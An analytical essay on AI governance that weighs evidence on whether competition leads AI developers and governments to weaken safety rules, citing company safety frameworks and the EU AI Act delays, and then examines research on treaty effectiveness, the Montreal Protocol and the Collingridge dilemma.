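Published safety policies are some of the best evidence on whether AI developers race, because a few of them state how the company will respond to competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. According to Fortune (2025), the clause was among the parts of the framework that drew criticism. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is about legal duties, OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

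The conditions limit OpenAI, but they could still allow its safeguards to weaken slowly. Once a careless rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards and still pass its own test. Staying more protective than the rival would not prevent this if the rival's safeguards were very weak. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

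Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

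Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second list it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three cases that concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress, or concern rivals' safeguards more generally:

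| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
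| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no firm promise in the appendix for the case that worries people most, in which rivals are close behind and careless. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations the table does not cover. The first row matches the formal race model, in which a developer with a large, known lead can be more cautious. The other two rows could start a race to the top, since one company's improvement would put pressure on the next.

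These commitments may soon matter in practice. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

This is direct evidence that expected competition changed a company's promise, because Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It is not evidence that a rival has already forced Anthropic to release something unsafe. The policy describes a world in which careful developers stop while others go ahead, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". The new version promises less about pausing, but it adds regular public reports on risk, with outside review of at least some of them.

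In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. People familiar with the tests linked the change to pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI pointed to more efficient, automated testing. OpenAI's framework, published the same month, describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases. Either competition or better tools could explain the shorter tests.

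Companies have also copied one another's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within nine months of Anthropic's first. GovAI notes that such frameworks then became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's approach. Competitors therefore do not copy only each other's laxity, although a company gives up much less by writing a policy than by withholding a product.

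California offers mixed evidence. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it singled out large models regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California has more leading AI companies to lose than any other state and still raised its standards, though it may have raised them more without the threat of departures.

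### The delays to the EU's AI Act

Supporters of the race theory often cite Europe's decision to postpone part of the AI Act. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, were due to apply from August 2026. On 8 July 2026, less than a month before, EU lawmakers signed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now these:

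| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Officials cited both practical problems and competitiveness as reasons for the changes. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers wrote that the rules were harder to follow than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. They insisted that the changes would not reduce protection. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of the final vote, Cyprus's deputy minister for European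 affairs, Marilena Raouna, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

The first reason is true but incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August. They published the first standards only in October 2026. Without them, a company that wanted to obey the high-risk rules would have had to guess what regulators would accept. The delay affected the rules that depended most on those standards.

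Late standards explain only part of the amendment. Lawmakers also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, because that duty burdened smaller firms. Some of these changes may be sensible and routine. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mostly gave itself more time.

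Chatham House, a British think tank, puts more weight on competition. It describes a European shift from safety towards competitiveness and attributes it to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and worry about growth. It adds that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on the most general models while the Act was being negotiated.

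That earlier lobbying is better evidence of a race in frontier AI than the 2026 delay. Two governments wanted weaker rules for the models that matter most to cross-border safety, gave competition as the reason, and got much of what they asked for. The delay did not change the duties on those models, whose developers the Commission could fine from August 2026, as scheduled. It mostly affects systems whose victims would be Europeans, the case where Revesz's argument is strongest. The delay is consistent with a race, but also with a regulator that had fallen behind with its paperwork.

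The United States is also a poor fit for the theory that competition lowers safety standards. Its government talks more about winning than any other, yet in June 2026 it forced an American developer to withdraw two models because of a security risk. Competing governments may still impose strict rules when they think a product threatens them directly.

### Experts and experiments

Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks. The experts estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competition within five years from 16.6% to about 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons fell by similar amounts, to about 12% each. These results do not show that competition is easier to reduce than other risks, because Saeri and colleagues did not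 ask how tractable each risk was or say what the efforts would consist of. Each expert may have pictured different efforts, and risks with higher ratings also had more room to fall.

These numbers can't show that a race is happening. The description given to the experts already said that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they judged how bad the problem was, not whether it existed. They rated only the risks they knew about, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others in the field. When everyone on the panel chose their top three concerns, competition did not rank in the top five overall.

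*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players in an imaginary AI race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. It reports that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their appetite for risk alone could not explain the pattern. The game isolates the cause in a way that no study of real developers can, but it does not show how companies behave, since its players had no customers, regulators or reputation to lose.

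If the result carries over to the industry, developers in second and third place deserve the closest attention. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are usually at or near the front and publish the most.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could learn a good deal more from information that companies and governments already have or will soon produce:

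- **Testing time.** If developers shorten their tests after a rival's release and lengthen them when they have a comfortable lead, they are racing. If tests get shorter at a steady rate whatever rivals do, automation is the likelier cause. Researchers would also need to know how many dangerous faults the tests find, since a short test can be a good one.
- **The competitor clauses.** OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival. An announcement would be direct evidence of a race. A delay by Anthropic to match a competitor's safeguards would be direct evidence of the opposite.
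- **December 2027.** By then the missing European standards should be ready. If lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules again anyway, late paperwork will no longer be a believable reason.
- **Enforcement.** The studies of labour standards suggest looking past the laws to the number of investigations, inspectors and fines in Brussels and California, and to whether these fall when a competitor relaxes.
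- **Internal records.** California's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring out messages in which managers explain why they skipped or shortened a safety test. A manager who wrote that a rival was about to launch would have supplied the kind of proof that statistics on tax rates and labour rights can only approximate.

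## Do treaties change what states do?

If fear of competitors keeps governments from acting, a treaty helps only by making them do something they would not otherwise have done. Compliance alone can't show whether it did. A government may keep every promise in a treaty because it promised only what it had already planned, and a government that breaks half its promises may still do more than it would have done without the treaty.

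### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, and colleagues. The team reviewed 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

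*International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) had set out the method in advance. Two people would screen each record independently. The outcome could be almost anything measurable that bears on health, including carbon emissions, armed conflict and trade. Because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random, the team expected no randomised trials and planned to rate each study for the biases that can arise without randomisation.

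Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. Among the treaties in this second group, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also tended to do better than those negotiated by many. These findings suggest that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and recommendations, is unlikely to have its intended effects.

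One study might count tonnes of sulphur and another might score the use of torture, so the team could not average the results directly. Instead, it converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result with a Z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Z does not measure how large an effect is. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, would score only 2. The synthesis is therefore much better evidence of how clearly researchers detected effects in each policy area than of how large those effects were.

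Individual studies give a better idea of size:

- **Trade.** Andrew Rose found in 2004 little evidence that members of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor traded more than other countries. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei replied in 2007 that the system had more than doubled world trade, mostly by increasing the imports of rich countries.
- **Climate.** Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut a country's own emissions by about 7%. But these countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so the emissions behind everything they consumed did not fall.
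- **Tobacco.** *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared cigarette consumption after governments adopted the convention in 2003 with the earlier trend. World consumption had already been falling, and it did not start to fall faster.

The tobacco result also differed between rich and poorer countries. Compared with a forecast based on earlier years, annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult lower in rich countries and more than 500 higher in poorer ones. Tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. If so, the treaty reduced smoking where governments applied it but increased it elsewhere.

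### Signing what they already intended

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Every member did so, and together they cut emissions by more than half. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) compared members with other European countries, adjusted for the factors that led some countries to join, and found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. The countries that signed were largely those already switching to cleaner fuels or fitting filters.

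The selection problem is that states may join treaties that require only what they already planned to do. If ten countries plan to cut pollution by 30%, ten plan no cuts, and only the first ten sign a treaty, members' cuts will be 30 percentage points larger than non-members' even though the treaty changed nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties ask for little more than states would do anyway.

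Researchers have several ways to account for states joining treaties they were already likely to keep, and the choice of method can change the result, even when the studies cover much the same countries. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for imports were less likely to do so later. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged countries to accept the obligation only once they were ready to keep it, and that most of the effect disappeared after she corrected for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then paired each country that had accepted the obligation with a similar one that had not, and again found an effect.

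Aichele and Felbermayr looked for something that made a country more likely to accept a Kyoto target but had no effect of its own on emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, which the same governments tended to join. The method works only if those governments did not also have greener policies for other reasons, and nobody can fully check that.

Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in Hoffman's synthesis, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring the treaties. Such a government might have become more repressive even without the treaty.

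The UN convention against torture was associated with worse ratings based on Amnesty International's reports, but part of this apparent harm may come from the measurements. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. After he corrected for this, governments that had ratified the convention had better records than those that had not, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found improvements mainly in countries that were partly democratic or changing, where campaigners and courts could use a treaty against their own government. Such improvements may not show up in an average over all countries.

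Non-members are an imperfect comparison group too, because treaties influence them. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that when one state ratifies an environmental treaty, others become more likely, or sometimes less likely, to ratify it or a related treaty. If a treaty also leads non-members to improve, comparing them with members understates its effect.

### How far to trust the synthesis

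States have made more than 250,000 treaties, and the synthesis combined results for 53. Most of the rest are agreements between two countries, which it left out, but many others cover routine matters that few political scientists think to evaluate. Post crosses borders and airliners use common radio procedures partly because governments agreed on rules. Such treaties mostly solve coordination problems, as technical standards do, so leaving them out makes treaties in general look worse but matters little for judging treaties on dangerous technology.

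"No measurable effect" can also mean either that a treaty did nothing or that the data are too poor to show what it did. If a study estimated that a treaty cut emissions by 5%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, Z would be 1.25 and the study would count as finding no significant effect. But journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, which would normally make treaties look more effective than they are, so the weak results are harder to dismiss.

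The finding on enforcement is a correlation. Governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply, so strong enforcement may reflect members' commitment as well as improve their behaviour. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, according to Poirier. An exporter who loses sales when a foreign government breaks a trade rule will quickly complain to its own government, which can threaten to retaliate even if the treaty has no formal penalty, whereas victims of torture have no foreign government to do this for them.

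Studies found the largest effects around the time a treaty was signed, much smaller ones after ratification, and none after it entered into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiations change governments through public attention and contact between officials. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when their conduct was already improving. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, because a treaty's penalties normally apply only after it enters into force. The two findings come from different comparisons, so both could be correct, but it is hard to tell from them what negotiators should do.

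*Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) examines labour, environmental and human rights clauses in trade agreements across more than 120 countries, separating enforceable clauses from the rest. It finds no evidence that clauses on labour or civil rights improved conditions, and mixed evidence for environmental clauses. The success of trade treaties may therefore not carry over to rules with other aims. Even a legally enforceable clause may have little effect if no government is willing to disrupt its trade over it.

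### The treaty that phased out CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) escaping from fridges and spray cans are stable enough to survive for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Because the reactions that destroy ozone also regenerate the chlorine, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

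Governments acted first on the easiest use of CFCs, spray cans. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But CFCs remained in fridges, air conditioners, insulating foam and the solvents that cleaned electronics. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It said for years that the evidence fell short, and it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely.

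In May 1985 three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted so large a loss, and the scientists had not proved that CFCs caused it. The following year DuPont and an American industry group began to support international limits, because they expected Congress to act and a treaty would also bind their European and Japanese competitors. DuPont also knew that its possible substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

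Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol in September 1987. It was a modest agreement that would only have halved CFC use in rich countries. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out in early March 1988. That month an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over North America and Europe too, and within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments then tightened the schedule twice:

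| Meeting | CFC limits for rich countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Poorer countries had ten more years before their first limits applied, and after 1990 their deadline for the main phase-out was 2010. A separate fund helped them pay for the phase-out.

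The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure made rapid changes possible. Negotiators seek consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits. Since the London changes, that majority must also include most of the rich countries voting and most of the poorer ones. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification by parliaments. Expert panels regularly report on the ozone layer and which uses of CFCs have workable substitutes, so delegates know what they can ask for. For example, when the experts found no good substitute for CFCs in asthma inhalers, governments allowed an exemption.

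The Protocol also gave countries a commercial reason to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. South Korea, which exported a lot of electrical goods, joined in 1992, and observers have often attributed the decision to these restrictions. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the limits anyway.

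Negotiators had also wanted to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because a cleaned board shows no trace of the solvent. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

### The fall in production and the recovery

The world produced more than a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, but by 2010 reported production for ordinary uses had almost ended. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, said in November 2026 that the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

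The ozone layer recovers slowly because ozone-depleting gases already released stay in the air. Every four years the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment. According to the 2022 edition, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

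The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. Scientists quoted by NOAA (2026) calculated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been as abundant as they were at their peak around 2000.

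The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, meaning ingredients for other chemicals such as plastics. Governments can therefore fully comply with a treaty like this while part of the problem grows. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption rested on the assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. Industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris together could set it back by up to a decade.

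### How much of the fall the Protocol caused

The most dramatic estimates compare the real world with one in which CFC use kept growing. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated growth of 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This shows how much damage continued growth would have done, but not all of the difference is due to the treaty, because governments and companies would have made some of the reductions without it.

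Some of those reductions would certainly have happened without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the original Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States alone made the cuts, the cost would be the same and the benefits would be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. These figures depend heavily on the value the agency put on lives saved far in the future, but the country would have gained by acting alone even if the benefits were a twentieth as large. It therefore did not face the prisoner's dilemma in which countries A and B both held back.

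James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied CFC emissions in 61 countries from 1986 to 1989, mostly before the Montreal Protocol's limits applied. The pattern of early cuts was consistent with countries following their own interests, with richer countries cutting more. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the Protocol might be largely symbolic. But companies already knew in 1987 that limits were coming, so some of the early cuts may have been a response to the treaty. The study also ends before the phase-out began and before most poorer countries joined.

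The case that the treaty changed what states did is stronger for those later years. China and India were expanding CFC production in the late 1980s to supply fridges to a growing middle class, and had far less to gain than the United States from acting alone, partly because darker skin gives more protection against skin cancer. Both joined after the parties agreed on aid and a later deadline at the 1990 meeting. Without the treaty, they would probably have phased out CFCs eventually, as foreign manufacturers abandoned them, but it is hard to see why they would have finished by 2010.

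Governments extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which provides a further test. Industry had adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs. They do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, so phasing them down did not offer the large health benefits that had attracted rich countries to the first phase-out. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all the countries bound by the amendment had met their first targets by October 2026, and world HFC production had peaked in 2023 and fallen in 2024. First targets are usually the easiest, and some governments had their own HFC rules before the amendment, so selection may explain part of this success too.

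### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that someone seemed to be making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam in buildings and fridges still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have been shrinking, so the amount in the air should have kept falling at least as fast. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The increase was small compared with the more than 300,000 tonnes emitted each year in the late 1980s, but leaks from old foam could not plausibly explain it.

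The first measurements pointed only to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with data from two monitoring stations, on a South Korean island and a Japanese island. When the instruments recorded a burst of CFC-11, the scientists used weather models to trace where the air had been in the previous days. The tracks from many episodes converged on the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase.

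Years earlier, the Chinese government had banned CFC-11, as the Protocol required. After the reports, it inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal stocks and closed production sites, and in 2020 a court sent the head of an insulation company to prison for buying the gas. By 2019, emissions from eastern China and worldwide had both fallen back to about their levels before 2013. Other members asked China for explanations at treaty meetings but imposed no trade penalties.

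This outcome seems to conflict with the synthesis, in which transparency made no detectable difference. Here, published measurements were enough to embarrass a government into enforcing a law it already had. The government gave up little, since the illegal foam makers were a minor industry. Publicity might not have worked if the violator had been a state company that the government wanted to protect.

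Nobody has established where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from, because much of the world has no monitoring station nearby. According to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting, members again discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them or on stronger measures against illegal trade. For HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, emissions measured in the air still don't match what countries report, and members responded by encouraging each other to share data voluntarily. The existing monitoring network is also shrinking, according to a WMO warning reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

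### What another treaty could copy

The Montreal Protocol benefited from several lucky conditions. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. Substitutes were cheaper than industry had predicted, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or stop cleaning them. The gases also mix into the air, so scientists in other countries can measure them without permission. Most unusually, the largest producing country stood to gain even by acting alone. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of research in a specialist journal, calls a problem "benign" when countries want the same thing, and notes that some scholars put ozone in this category for the European Community.

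Frontier AI perhaps has one of these advantages, since only a few companies develop it. DuPont eventually had an equally profitable replacement to sell, but a company that holds back a model because it could help someone write dangerous software usually does not. Air sampling also cannot detect a training run.

Negotiators can reproduce other features more easily. They can start with limits that most states will accept and let a large majority tighten them without a new round of ratification. They can set up expert panels that report on a fixed schedule, and give countries with fewer resources more time to comply. They can also include trade limits, although these work best on goods that customs officers can recognise, such as specialised chips.

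The adjustment procedure may be the hardest of these to transfer to AI, because states have to trust it before they know how others will use it. Governments accepted it for a short list of chemicals with known functions. A government that believes its military position will depend on AI is unlikely to let two-thirds of other countries change its limits on six months' notice.

### How researchers could isolate a treaty's effect

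The best evidence would come from obligations whose timing or content a state did not choose. Suppose six governments ratify a treaty that takes effect once ten have done so. The date then depends on the other four. If the first six change their behaviour on that date rather than when they ratified, the legal obligation probably made the difference. Similarly, when a majority of members votes to tighten a limit, researchers can check whether the outvoted countries comply and what they had planned before the vote. Such votes have been rare under the Montreal Protocol because its members nearly always reach consensus.

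Internal government and company records would help with the cases that statistics can't settle. If cabinet papers showed that a government rejected CFC controls before a treaty meeting and accepted them afterwards, citing the trade restrictions, they would be much better evidence of the treaty's influence than the date on which South Korea joined. DuPont's investment plans for CFC substitutes could show whether its managers were responding to the treaty or to expected American law.

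Researchers could start studying the Council of Europe's AI convention before it takes effect by recording which AI laws each signatory has, which bills are before its parliament and how many people it employs to enforce those laws. The European Union would be a poor test of whether the convention changes what states do, because it passed the AI Act before ratifying the convention and could comply without changing anything. A country that has no AI law and no plans for one when it ratifies would be a much better test, especially if a similar neighbour stays out.

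## Can governments act before a technology is entrenched?

When governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, companies had been selling them for more than half a century. Nobody in the 1930s had reason to worry about the ozone layer, and CFCs looked much safer than the poisonous gases they replaced in refrigerators. Homes, supermarkets and factories around the world depended on CFCs by the time scientists understood the danger.

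The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the effects of smog and traffic, they had built suburbs that nobody could live in without a car.

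Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion today. If a government waits ten years, it will know whether the technology is dangerous. But if the technology is dangerous, it will have done $10 billion of harm by then, and the rule will cost $15 billion because companies will have to replace their equipment. Waiting therefore costs $25 billion if the technology is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, so the government should act now if it thinks the chance of danger is above 8%. However, one expert may put that chance at 1% and another at 30%, with little evidence to show who is right.

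Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct, so that an early mistake would matter less. Following this advice is hard for one government and harder when many have to agree.

### Why agreement is hard both early and late

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, the political scientist Florian Rabitz (2025) applies the dilemma to relations between states. He argues that two obstacles block deep agreement on new technologies, and that a third replaces those two as they fade.

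Uncertainty is one obstacle to acting early. Governments don't yet know what harm a new technology might do, whether it will work or whether it will be profitable. They therefore disagree about how much they would lose under a rule, and a government that dislikes a rule can cite this uncertainty as a reason to refuse it.

The other obstacle is unequal capacity. Countries that have the technology get most of its benefits and can leave part of the risk to others, while countries without it mainly see the risk. For example, governments with strong cyber forces are less interested in international limits on cyberwarfare than governments without them. Both obstacles tend to shrink as scientists learn more and other countries catch up, so binding agreements become easier to reach.

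By then the technology is locked in, meaning that it and the rules around it have become hard to change. Companies have built factories, workers have learned skills, and ministries have written laws on the assumption that the technology will stay. Early soft law adds to the problem, because negotiators usually build on existing guidelines instead of starting again. Rabitz therefore expects guidelines to harden into treaties over time while their content stays much the same.

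### Synthetic biology

Rabitz's example of a new technology is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. Scientists can build a genome from chemicals or try to spread an engineered gene through an entire wild species. An organism released in one country could easily cross into another.

International rules on it are few and weak. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the possible misuse of synthetic biology without agreeing on specific rules. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat what they had already promised.

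Synthetic biology faces both early obstacles. Governments have struggled to agree on how it differs from ordinary genetic engineering. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Countries with little research of their own ask for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' patents or require burdensome risk assessments. Rabitz finds no lock-in so far, which would make this the easiest time to act.

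The case fits the theory, but governments may instead have written few rules because they did not yet know which ones would help. American officials relaxed their strict 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA within a few years, which would have been much harder if the guidelines had been part of a treaty. Rabitz assumes that stronger rules would have brought benefits all countries could share, which is difficult to show for a technology whose effects nobody can predict.

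### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

Rabitz uses nuclear power as the example of an old technology. The first plants opened in the 1950s, and by 2024 reactors were running in 32 countries. Governments had learned a lot about accidents, waste and costs. They had also created ministries, laboratories and international agencies to promote nuclear power. These bodies often had close links to the armed forces.

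After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days. By then, workers arriving at a Swedish nuclear plant had set off radiation alarms. On 26 September, five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to notify others quickly if an accident could send a significant amount of radiation across its borders. The other sets out how states request and provide help in a nuclear emergency.

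Both conventions deal with what happens after a nuclear accident, not with how governments build or run reactors. Much of their content was already in guidelines the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Negotiators turned these voluntary guidelines into duties, which is the pattern Rabitz predicts.

Governments addressed prevention in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which turned non-binding safety principles into law. Article 6 requires a state to close an old plant that it cannot make safe, but lets it consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding how soon. A country that depends heavily on a dangerous reactor may therefore keep it running longer. Members report on their own plants and question each other's reports, but face no penalty for a bad report.

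The Fukushima accident of 2011 did little to change this. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and existing plants to move towards the same standard. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

### What would refute the theory

The quick agreement after Chernobyl only moderately supports the theory. It fits the prediction that states will agree more easily on an old technology but will add little of substance. However, the experts who drafted the two conventions had about four weeks, and people working that fast will reuse existing texts whether or not the technology is entrenched.

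The 1994 convention is a better test because negotiators had more time. But governments have never liked foreign officials inspecting their power stations for safety, and that could explain the convention's weakness just as well as lock-in. Rabitz chose the two cases as typical examples, not as a statistical test of the theory, and he had to judge what states would have agreed to without lock-in.

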